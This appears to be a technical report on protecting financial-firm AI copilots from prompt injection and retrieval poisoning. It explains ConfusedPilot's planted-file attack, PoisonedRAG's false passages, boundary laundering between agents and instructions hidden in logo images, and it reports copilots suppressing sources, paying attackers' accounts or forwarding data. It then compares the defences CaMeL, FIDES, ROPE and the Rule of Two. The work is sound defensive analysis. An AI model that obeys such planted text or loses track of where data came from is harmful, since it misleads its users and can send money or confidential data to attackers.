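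The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for a more detailed signed record, called Content Credentials. The record can list the device or program that made a file, later edits, and any other files used to make it. Companies have adopted the standard mostly for pictures and video. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that can add credentials, Google's Pixel 10 phones add them to photographs, and Adobe's editing software and OpenAI's image generator support them. The standard also covers PDFs, but invoices and contracts seldom have credentials, and many websites remove them from pictures that users upload. A missing credential is therefore not a sign of forgery. Even a valid credential doesn't prove that a file is authentic. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates for one camera model after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it should not have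 signed.

For the next few years, C2PA will probably matter more to an insurer that receives photographs of damaged cars than to a payments team.

### The false sales report

A false document in a shared store can mislead every colleague whose copilot retrieves it. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, mainly from the University of Texas at Austin, showed this with Microsoft's office copilot in *ConfusedPilot* (2024). Their example is an invented clothing company with three employees. Alice, a regional manager, writes the quarterly sales report. Bob, a director, asks Copilot about sales before he decides whether to expand. Eve, who works under Alice, puts a false report in the shared folder saying that sales have collapsed.

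Eve's attack failed when her file contained only false figures, because Copilot showed Bob both reports, with their authors and links to the files, and he could see that they contradicted each other. When the file also contained planted instructions, Copilot gave him only the false version. Other planted instructions made Copilot leave out its sources or refuse to answer questions on a topic. Eve had no access to Bob's account and only had to share a file with him.

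RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how soon the answers changed. It took 74 seconds with one malicious file among 100 genuine files on the topic, and almost seven minutes with 50 among 500. They didn't report a success rate, and Microsoft has changed Copilot a great deal since 2024, so the experiment is better evidence of how such an attack works than of how often it would succeed today.

Copilot kept using the false figures for about 42 seconds after Eve deleted her report, because it answers from an index, a searchable copy of the files that it updates at intervals. The figures can last longer if Bob has already saved Copilot's answer in a report of his own. Other employees' copilots can then retrieve them from a file with Bob's name on it. To find and remove every copy, the company would need a record of which files went into each of Copilot's answers.

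### What a citation shows

Citations helped Bob notice the conflict when Eve's file contained no instructions. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information* recommends that financial firms cite the exact passage and, ideally, the exact version of the document that the copilot used. Without the version, a link in Monday's answer may lead to text that no longer supports it if somebody edits the policy on Tuesday. FINOS also wants the copilot to indicate when it is drawing on general knowledge from its training, because it has no document to cite for that knowledge.

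Conventional software can confirm that a cited document exists, that the search retrieved it for this question, and that a quoted sentence or figure appears in it. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is harder. For example, an answer may quote a real sentence about last year's fee to support a claim about this year's. A second language model can score how well the passage matches the claim, though the score can be wrong. FINOS suggests flagging citations that may be less relevant.

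The example in ConfusedPilot contains a mistake of this kind. Copilot's answer, as printed in the paper, attributes Alice's revenue figures to Eve's report and swaps the two links. The mistake may be the paper's and not Copilot's, but either way, a reader who didn't open the links would have missed it.

An accurate citation doesn't make a claim true. If the analyst asks for Marlow Print's account number, the copilot may give the attacker's number and cite his email. The citation would lead to that email, which would contain the number and fully support the answer. FINOS advises firms to teach users about this limit.

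An attacker who can plant instructions can also ask the copilot to omit the citation, as ConfusedPilot and EchoLeak demonstrated. The software should therefore list every document it gave to the model, whether or not the model mentions it. The list will be longer, since it may include documents the model ignored, but planted text can't remove anything from it.

### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

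Eve's file needed instructions to suppress Alice's report. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether false information could have the same effect without instructions. They used three public collections of questions, each with its own store of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia or the web. From each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They added five false passages per question to the store. The attacker could not read the store or query the model.

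The search step makes this possible. The software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the passages that score highest on

score = similarity(question, passage)

This score does not depend on who wrote the passage, so a false passage on the right subject can outrank a genuine one, however many other passages the store contains.

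With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in the first collection, 99% in the second and 91% in the third. The attacker planted five passages for each question, and the system retrieved five. In the first collection, about 96% of the passages retrieved and passed to the model were planted. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

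False statements also worked better than planted instructions, partly because the search retrieved the instructions less often. The instructions succeeded for 62% of the questions in the first collection. A detector that looks for instructions would miss the false statements.

Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the attack either. Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, and when the attacker had no knowledge of the search system, none of the answers changed. A bank that tests its copilot with a fixed set of questions would miss the attack unless the set included a targeted question.

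### What defences have achieved

Zou and colleagues tried several defences. The table gives the attack success rate with PaLM 2 on three collections (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO), again for an attacker without knowledge of the search system.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Reword the question before the search | 87% | 93% | 79% |
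| Remove identical passages | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Assess the relevance of passages first (CRAG) | 78% | 76% | 74% |

Removing duplicates had no effect because the planted passages were all worded differently. Assessing relevance helped somewhat, but the planted passages were relevant, though false. A filter for unnatural writing also failed because the passages read like ordinary prose.

Retrieving more passages worked better. When the system retrieved 50 instead of five, at most a tenth of them could be planted, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. That is still far too high, and the model has to read ten times as much text for each question.

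Later work has made it harder to rely on genuine passages outnumbering planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports that its attack outperformed earlier ones. A firm could have the model answer from each passage separately and take the most common answer, so that four genuine passages would outvote one planted text. This suits questions that many sources answer. But inside a bank, the agreed fee may appear in only one memo, and an attacker could then win the vote by planting two texts.

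The four defences that Zou and colleagues describe in most detail use the text or number of passages, but not their origin. If the document store reliably records who saved each file, the software can count all files from one account as a single vote, however differently they are worded. It can also draw its answers about bank policy solely from a folder that only a few people may edit. The Marlow Print analyst's colleagues could still plant a false file elsewhere, but it would not affect those answers.

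How well this would work in a real bank is uncertain. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, found that many defences have so far been tested only on simplified benchmarks, not under real financial operating conditions. Restricting who can edit a folder also doesn't keep its contents accurate. FINOS warns that outdated or incorrect documents in a poorly maintained store end up in answers even without an attacker, so somebody has to review the folder and remove old versions.

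### The cost of requiring a verified origin

Telling a copilot to ignore everything without a verified origin would exclude a large part of a bank's archive. Contracts from before the bank used digital signatures have none, and when a bank moves files to a new system, that system may list the account that ran the transfer as the creator of every file. Signing the old files now would protect them against later changes, but it could not show who wrote them or whether somebody had already altered them.

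Outside research would suffer most. An analyst covering Tarn Foods needs newspaper articles, competitors' accounts and other banks' research notes. The bank can establish where some of this came from, for example by downloading company accounts directly from the official register. Much of the rest arrives as forwarded PDFs or copied text. If the copilot leaves that material out, its answer will be based mainly on the bank's own earlier opinions.

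For reading and summarising, displaying a text's origin makes more sense than excluding the text. Beside each source, the software can show whether it comes from the approved policy folder, a colleague, a supplier with an authenticated domain, or an unknown sender. This is more informative than spotlighting, which marks all outside text alike. The software should take these descriptions from its own records, because an attacker can write "verified supplier" in an email.

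## Checking the origin of values before the copilot acts

When a copilot only summarises, its software can show where each source came from and let the analyst judge. Payments need a stricter method because the money may be gone before anyone looks at the sources. Several research groups have built checks that run between the model and its tools. When the model writes a tool call, ordinary code traces where the values in the call came from and blocks it before it runs if an origin isn't acceptable. Planted text may still mislead the model, but it can't change the rules the code applies.

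In the Marlow Print case, the code has to determine whether the account number came from the firm's own supplier record, the supplier or somebody else.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Willison suggested in 2023 that developers split an assistant's work between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti, whose team built AgentDojo, and other researchers turned this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

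1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When a step requires an understanding of untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no privileged tools.
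4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks them against the firm's security policies before each tool call.

For the Marlow Print payment, the program would fetch the email thread, have the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and pay. If an email in the thread contained an instruction to forward the mailbox, the copilot wouldn't follow it, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

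Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the account number, though. The program pays whatever number the quarantined model finds in the thread. If that number is the attacker's, the money goes to the attacker even though every step runs as planned. To prevent this, the firm needs a policy that the account number for a payment must not depend on an email. The interpreter has the information to enforce such a policy once somebody writes it.

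The fixed plan is also CaMeL's main weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise the original tests on AgentDojo as showing much better security than spotlighting, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with four models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentDyn, where the copilot has to revise its plan as it learns more. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL didn't complete a single task, even with no attack under way.

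The likely reason is that the program can't change once it is running. In their trials, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan too early, before a tool's result showed that another step was needed. The privileged model also has to write code to parse results it hasn't seen, so the firm must document the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

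Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a more flexible system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its model can plan one step at a time. The software attaches two labels to all data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the copilot combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

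integrity(result) = untrusted if either input is untrusted

readers(result) = readers(first input) ∩ readers(second input)

In the Tarn Foods case, only the deal team may read the memo about the bid, while the whole bank may read last week's research note. Only the deal team would be allowed to read a summary that draws on both, however the model worded it.

FIDES checks these labels against two basic policies before a tool call. It executes a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call comes from trusted data. It sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The second policy, which protects confidentiality, would not on its own stop a planted instruction from triggering a message, but it limits what information each recipient can receive.

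Applied simply, the integrity policy would make a copilot almost useless, because once the model has read a single outside email, everything it writes is untrusted and the software blocks every payment for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a placeholder for the email, which it can pass to a tool or a quarantined model without reading the content. The developer can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, for instance on whether an email asks for a meeting. Such an answer is only one bit, too little to carry a planted instruction, so a policy can let it influence an action. An account number needs far more than one bit, and restricting the answer to the right format would not exclude an attacker's number, which has the same format as the genuine one.

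Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded without any defence, 21 with FIDES but no policy checks, and none with the checks switched on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Suite | Ordinary copilot | Ordinary copilot with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
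| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text helped in every suite except travel, but FIDES still lost nearly half of the banking tasks. Many of these ask the copilot to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a transaction. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the transaction, as its designers intended. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES recovered part of the loss in travel, completing 68% of the tasks, because o1 made better use of the hidden variables.

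The perfect security score needs two qualifications. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attacker writes into. A bank doesn't know in advance which fields its attackers will use, and wrongly labelling one as trusted leaves a gap. The policies in the test also checked only whether untrusted text could have influenced the decision to call a tool, not the tool's inputs, so a false account number in a hidden variable could have reached the payment tool. FIDES can also require a trusted origin for a particular input, and a payments team would need that setting.

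When a call is blocked, the software can ask a person instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that earlier studies counted every blocked call as a failure. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and describes the policies to the model so that it can take them into account when planning. Before opening a hidden variable, the model has to explain why it must and list the tool calls it plans to make next. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

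PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user then approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This would be dangerous in the Marlow Print case, because an analyst who endorsed the thread would make the attacker's email trusted along with the genuine invoice.

### ROPE: rules that depend on the request

CaMeL and FIDES treat a given source the same way in every task. But a user may want the copilot to take an address from a colleague's email in one task and ignore such addresses in another. ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, sets its rules for each task according to what the user asked for. The copilot can read everything and plan as it likes. ROPE checks only the sensitive parameters of state-changing tools, and accepts values from three trust anchors:

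| Anchor | Origin | In the Marlow Print case |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The user's request, or the user's own identity details as the platform holds them | An account number that the analyst types |
| T2 | An authenticated source that the request refers to | An email from Marlow Print's verified address |
| T3 | A protected record of the user's own data | The firm's supplier record, if outsiders cannot write to it |

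An origin qualifies as a trust anchor only if nobody can forge it and the user has authorised it. A digitally signed advertisement meets only the first condition, since its origin is certain but the user never asked for it.

Before any task begins, the firm lists its state-changing tools and their sensitive parameters, and gives each parameter a default rule. ROPE then handles a request in three steps:

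1. A language model called the router reads the request, the list with its default rules, and trusted facts such as the user's contact directory. It identifies the sources that the request names and changes any default that doesn't suit the task. It never reads an email or a file, so planted text can't influence it.
2. While the copilot works, ordinary code records the origin of every text that arrives. It relies on the platform's metadata and ignores what a text claims about itself. A file or web page without a verified author counts as untrusted from beginning to end, even if the user asked for it by name.
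3. When the copilot proposes a state-changing call, ordinary code compares each sensitive value with the texts that its rule accepts.

These are the available rules:

| Rule | Values it admits |
|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values from the request (T1) |
| SOURCED | Values from the request or a named source (T1 or T2) |
| RECORD | Values from the request or a protected record (T1 or T3) |
| CONST, ONEOF | One value, or a short list, that the router fixes from trusted input |
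| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router fixes a target that the user named; used for irreversible actions |
| DEST | Any file location outside system folders and password stores |
| FREE | Any value, such as the wording of an email |

The software executes a call only if every sensitive parameter passes:

execute the call ⇔ for every sensitive parameter p, value(p) ∈ Adm(rule for p)

For PROMPT, SOURCED and RECORD, the admitted set is

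Adm(rule) = {v : v appears whole in a text from an anchor that the rule accepts}

This set grows as the copilot reads more trusted texts, but the rules stay the same for the whole task. "Whole" means that the value can't be a fragment of something longer, so the attacker's evil.com doesn't pass if a trusted text mentions notevil.com. The comparison is literal, so a payments team should store account numbers in a single format. A number with spaces in the supplier record won't match the same number without spaces in the tool call.

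### What ROPE guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker's value cannot reach a parameter under PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD if it appears only in text that an attacker could write. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Origin integrity: the platform's records of origin are true. Each named source really wrote the texts under its name, and the protected records hold the user's own data.
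- Record integrity: whenever ROPE checks a call, the protected records contain only values of trusted origin.
- Completeness: the firm's list includes every state-changing tool and every parameter that could do harm.

A copilot that can edit records could break record integrity by itself. Suppose the rule for its supplier-update tool accepts account numbers from the supplier's email, and the copilot copies a false number into the supplier record. Even the RECORD rule will then allow the next payment to use that number, because it comes from the record. To exclude this case, the proof requires the rule for writing to a protected field to be at least as strict as every rule that later relies on the field. A payments copilot must therefore not copy account numbers from emails into the supplier record.

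They also prove that rewording planted text never changes ROPE's decision about a given value. An attacker can keep rephrasing text until some version gets past a detector. Under ROPE, rephrasing may still change what the copilot tries to do, but not whether a particular account number passes.

These guarantees cover only where a value came from, so an attacker may still be able to steer the copilot to a trusted but wrong value. If the copilot has read two suppliers' records during a task, RECORD allows either supplier's account number for the Marlow Print payment. The firm could close this gap by looking up the number under the payee's name and fixing it with CONST. Ma and colleagues' payment rules cover the recipient but not the amount, so the firm needs another control to catch an inflated invoice.

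### The Marlow Print payment under two rules

In the published tests, the default rule for a payment's recipient was SOURCED. The analyst asked for an invoice from Marlow Print, so the router could look up the supplier's email address in the firm's directory and treat it as a named source. A bank could choose RECORD instead. The two rules differ as follows:

| Account number the copilot proposes | SOURCED | RECORD |
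|---|---|---|
| The attacker's, from a forged or lookalike address | Blocked | Blocked |
| The attacker's, from Marlow Print's stolen mailbox | Admitted | Blocked |
| A genuine new number, from Marlow Print's mailbox | Admitted | Blocked |
| The number in the supplier record | Admitted only if Marlow Print's email also contains it | Admitted |

SOURCED works as long as email authentication identifies the real author. An email from the stolen mailbox passes authentication even though Marlow Print didn't write it, so the origin-integrity assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. SOURCED also requires the software to label an attached invoice with the email's verified sender. Otherwise, ROPE treats the attachment as a file with no verified author and rejects the number in it.

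RECORD blocks the attacker's number in every version of the attack, but it also blocks Marlow Print's new number if the supplier really has changed banks. No rule based on origin could allow one and block the other, because both numbers arrive from the same mailbox. Someone has to confirm the change outside email and update the record before the copilot can pay the new account.

RECORD is still the better choice for regular suppliers. They seldom change banks, and a delayed payment costs much less than €48,200 sent to a thief. It is less convenient for new suppliers, who have no record yet. In one harmless AgentDyn task, even the looser SOURCED rule was too strict. The user asked the copilot to get an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, a downloaded file without a verified author, so ROPE refused the payment. A firm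 would see similar refusals for each new supplier's first invoice until somebody created a record.

### The test against eleven defences

Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with eleven other defences on AgentDyn. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the copilot's model. Clean tasks are those with no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Clean tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
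| None | | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | Checks the origin of sensitive values | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifies text | 45.0% | 33.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 36.7% | 46.8% |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a plan made from the request | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 16.7% | 1.3% |
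| PFI | Hides untrusted text from the planning model | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| MELON | Reruns the task with parts masked and flags repeated calls | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls to what the request needs | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| Tool Filter | Has the model select its tools at the start | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI | Classifies text | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks sources | 0.0% | 0.0% |

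Apart from ROPE, the defences that left the copilot useful let through between 33% and 47% of the attacks. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, however, dating from 2024. The other three copilot models are more capable but no longer current:

| Model | Clean tasks, no defence | Clean tasks, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
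| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

The security result hardly depends on the model, as expected of a check that runs outside it. The loss in task completion varies much more between models. Without attacks, GPT-4o kept 84% of its task completion when ROPE was added, but Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 59%. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 37.0% of tasks with ROPE and 55.5% without it.

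ROPE's advantage was largest when the user named an action but left the copilot to find a value, as the analyst does in the Marlow Print case. Averaged over the four models, the copilot completed 44.2% of these tasks with ROPE and 24.2% with DRIFT, the best of the other defences with a low attack success rate. In one example, a user asked the copilot to summarise a document that Lily had shared by email and send her the summary. DRIFT's plan contained a guessed address for Lily, so DRIFT rejected the real one. PFI hid her address from the planning model, which chose the user's own address by mistake. ROPE accepted the real address because it came from Lily's email.

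Hiding text can also cause new harm. In another task, the user asked to have access keys sent to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, and the planning model made one up. The keys went to the invented address, although no attacker was involved.

On the simpler AgentDojo tasks, ROPE was no longer clearly ahead, because DRIFT and Progent also combined high utility with low attack success. ROPE's attack success rate in the three suites tested was 3.7% to 4.6%, depending on the model. In the banking suite it was zero for all three models.

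Attacks designed against ROPE had little success. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, which repeatedly rewrites a planted text to get it past a running defence. With Qwen3-235B on AgentDyn, this raised DRIFT's attack success rate from 7.1% to 28.5% but had a negligible effect on ROPE's. Attacks that spread their goal over several steps, a technique from the AgentLAB benchmark, succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 71.0% of cases without a defence and in none with ROPE.

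All of these results need independent confirmation, because ROPE shares authors with the main benchmark (AgentDyn), the adaptive attack (AutoDojo) and the closest competitor (DRIFT). ROPE's developers also corrected the scoring of three attack goals, partly because the original scoring counted some blocked attempts as successes. The correction was reasonable and applied to every defence, but it is another reason for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

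### How much depends on the router

The router was Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than any of the copilots in the test. When Ma and colleagues tried cheaper routers with GPT-4o-mini as the copilot's model, ROPE's attack success rate rose to 5.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and to 1.7% with the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The cheaper routers loosened the default rules too often. Over AgentDyn's 60 tasks, Opus loosened two rules, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67.

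A firm can prevent this by having the software discard any change that makes a rule looser than its default. Under that restriction, no attack succeeded with any router, but the cheaper routers completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of clean tasks. A bank should use the restriction at least for payments, with RECORD as the default for account numbers. A router's mistake could then delay a payment but could not make the software accept an account number from an email.

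ROPE is useful only if its rules fit the task. When Ma and colleagues removed the router and required every value to come from the request, the copilot completed 18.3% of clean tasks. When they accepted any value the copilot had come across, it completed 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. The default rules alone stopped every attack and allowed 25.0% of clean tasks.

When no attack was under way, ROPE caused fewer than half of the copilot's failures. Across both benchmarks and all models, the copilot failed 215 of 411 clean tasks, and ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written, as with the electricity bill. Most of the other failures also occurred without any defence.

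### Several agents working together

Firms often divide a copilot's work among several agents, each with its own model and tools. A coordinating agent might have one agent read the mail and another make the payment. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL inside every agent doesn't protect the whole system.

In their experiment, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. That agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans. The coordinator then sent the summary, including the planted instruction, to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it took the instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a plan that sent the summary to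 both Julie and the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request can cause it if agents can include tool results in their messages to each other. ROPE would have a similar problem if a payment agent treated the coordinator's message as the user's request. An account number from an email would then pass as T1.

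The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries messages that contain only instructions, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result. The other carries values from tools, along with a record of their sources, and the receiving agent's planning model can't access it. A payment agent would get the instruction to pay the supplier and, separately, an account number whose record shows that it came from an email.

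The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL involved boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the two strongest. CaMeL may therefore become more practical as models get better at planning in advance.

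GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that firms don't need these checks, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks and participants in a large public contest successfully attacked every leading model tested. A model that ignores planted instructions can also treat a false account number in a polite email as genuine.

As tested, Multi-CaMeL would not have stopped that payment either, because the researchers switched off all security policies and measured only whether planted text could change a plan. The interpreter also has a known gap in tracking indirect dependence. If untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, a value the program sets in that branch may keep a trusted label.

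### Labels for text hidden in images

Many copilots now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) examined an attack on such systems in October 2026. The attacker hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. The logo looks normal and contains no readable text, so a text scanner finds nothing. A tool that extracts hidden data or text from images later recovers the instruction, and other agents receive it as an ordinary result.

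Their defence tracks where data came from rather than trying to recognise poisoned images. The MCP layer, the software that relays every tool call, labels the output of any decoding tool as untrusted. It signs the label with a secret key that the agents don't have, so a compromised agent can't forge one. It also keeps its own record of which untrusted outputs have entered each agent's context. Before a critical call, such as sending an email or exporting passwords, it checks this record and blocks the call if anything untrusted contributed to it.

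In tests with 24 hidden instructions, every attack worked on the undefended system. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching filter each let 62.5% through, and the new defence stopped all 24. The test was small and was run by the defence's designers. The defence's guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the MCP layer, so a tool that the firm connects some other way is unprotected.

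Yocam and colleagues' rule is stricter than ROPE's. ROPE lets a copilot read an untrusted invoice and then pay the account listed in the supplier record. Yocam and colleagues' rule would block that payment if the invoice arrived as a scan, because text recognition counts as decoding. In their trials, the copilot could complete only 67% of legitimate tasks until they added an audited procedure for clearing decoded content as trusted, which raised the figure to 100%. A finance department that receives many scanned invoices would use this procedure constantly, and each clearance is another opportunity for a mistake.

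### False answers and harmful messages

None of these systems checks whether an answer is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES would keep the email from triggering an unauthorised action, but the user would still get the empty summary. These systems would also have let through the false identity check at bunq, since the assistant only displayed a message.

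ROPE's remaining failures were mostly of this type. Ma and colleagues found 51 successful stock attacks across both benchmarks and all models. In 23 of them, the harm was in the copilot's reply to the user, which recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the copilot sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. For example, a user asked the copilot to send Alice a summary of an article, and text planted in the article got it to send her a phishing link as well. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice and its rules don't restrict the wording of a message. A filter on links could catch that case. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write.

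Small leaks can also get past FIDES. It controls the data that goes into a tool call, but an outsider who can see which calls the copilot makes may infer something from the choice. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out too many legitimate tasks. The leak would hardly matter in most offices, but it could matter to a deal team, because its secrets can consist of very little information.

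Origin checks also have no effect when a person acts on the answer, as Bob might with the false sales figures in ConfusedPilot. In that case the copilot calls no state-changing tool, so there is no call to block.

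## Limiting the copilot's tools and permissions

Besides running origin checks on each tool call before it executes, a firm can remove tools or narrow their permissions so that a deceived copilot can do less harm. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that every program gets only the access its task requires. OpenAI advises enterprises that access controls must hold even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. A firm should therefore judge each limit by how much harm the copilot could still do if planted text fully controlled the model.

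### From read-only access to separate agents

The strictest limit lets the copilot read and answer but not change anything, pay anyone or send email. The copilot can still give a false answer, like the fake identity check at bunq. It may also leak data through a look-up tool that contacts outside servers, as in the CoSnitch attack, unless the firm blocks such requests or restricts them to approved addresses.

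The copilot's read access also matters. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend treating the user's own access rights as a maximum and reducing the copilot's rights further where possible. For example, a payments copilot does not need access to deal folders, even if its user has it.

A copilot with drafting rights can write an email or prepare a payment, which a person then sends or releases. How much harm it can still do depends on what that person notices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reply that carries confidential data in non-printing characters, which are invisible on the screen. Software can easily delete these characters from every draft. A wrong account number is harder to catch because it looks like a correct one.

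With a fixed list, the copilot can send messages or payments on its own, but only to recipients the firm has approved. If the list contains account numbers from the supplier record and the copilot can't edit the list, it can't pay the attacker in the Marlow Print case. It could still pay the wrong supplier, or pay Marlow Print twice, but the firm has a good chance of getting money back from a supplier it knows. A list of email recipients gives less protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating internal messages as safe, since an attacker may want the copilot to ask an employee to approve something or ignore an alert. In a bank, an internal message could also give a trader the price of the Tarn Foods bid.

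Limits on amount and rate don't prevent fraud, but they cap the loss:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

Suppose the payment system lets the copilot pay up to €50,000 at a time and €150,000 a day. The false Marlow Print payment of €48,200 would go through, and an attacker who stayed unnoticed for three days could take €450,000. A limit of €10,000 per payment would block the €48,200 payment, but a deceived copilot could split it into five payments of €9,640. A daily limit for each payee prevents this, and the firm can set it very low for accounts it has never paid. Limiting how many emails the copilot can send helps against mass phishing, but doesn't stop it from leaking a takeover price, which fits in one message.

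The firm can also limit how long the copilot's rights last. A credential is the digital pass that software presents to another system. If the copilot holds a permanent credential with all of the analyst's rights, an attacker can use planted text to misuse any of them at any time. The firm can instead issue a credential for each task, such as one that allows a single payment to Marlow Print and expires after ten minutes. An attacker who deceives the copilot can then misuse only that payment, and a stolen credential soon stops working. But the payment can still go to the attacker unless the credential also specifies the account number.

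The least restrictive arrangement keeps all the rights but divides them between agents. One agent reads outside mail and has no tools, while another makes payments and never sees the mail. Planted text can fully control the reading agent, but that agent can only pass on false data. If the software restricts that data to a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount, and the paying agent takes the account number from the supplier record, the worst result is a wrong or unnecessary payment to a real supplier. If the reading agent can pass on free text, the paying agent may receive the planted instruction too, as happened in the multi-agent tests of CaMeL.

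### The Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published a simple test for such designs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: It processes untrustworthy input.
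- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties within one context window should not act autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. The main difference from the trifecta is that property C covers payments and deletions as well as leaks.

| Copilot | A | B | C | How it can comply |
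|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research summariser | Outside articles and reports | Internal research, if connected | Web requests | Work without internal files |
| Inbox assistant | Email from strangers | The mailbox | Sending email | Send only to trusted recipients, or after approval |
| Payments assistant | Invoices | The payment system | Payments | Have a person or a reliable check validate each payment |

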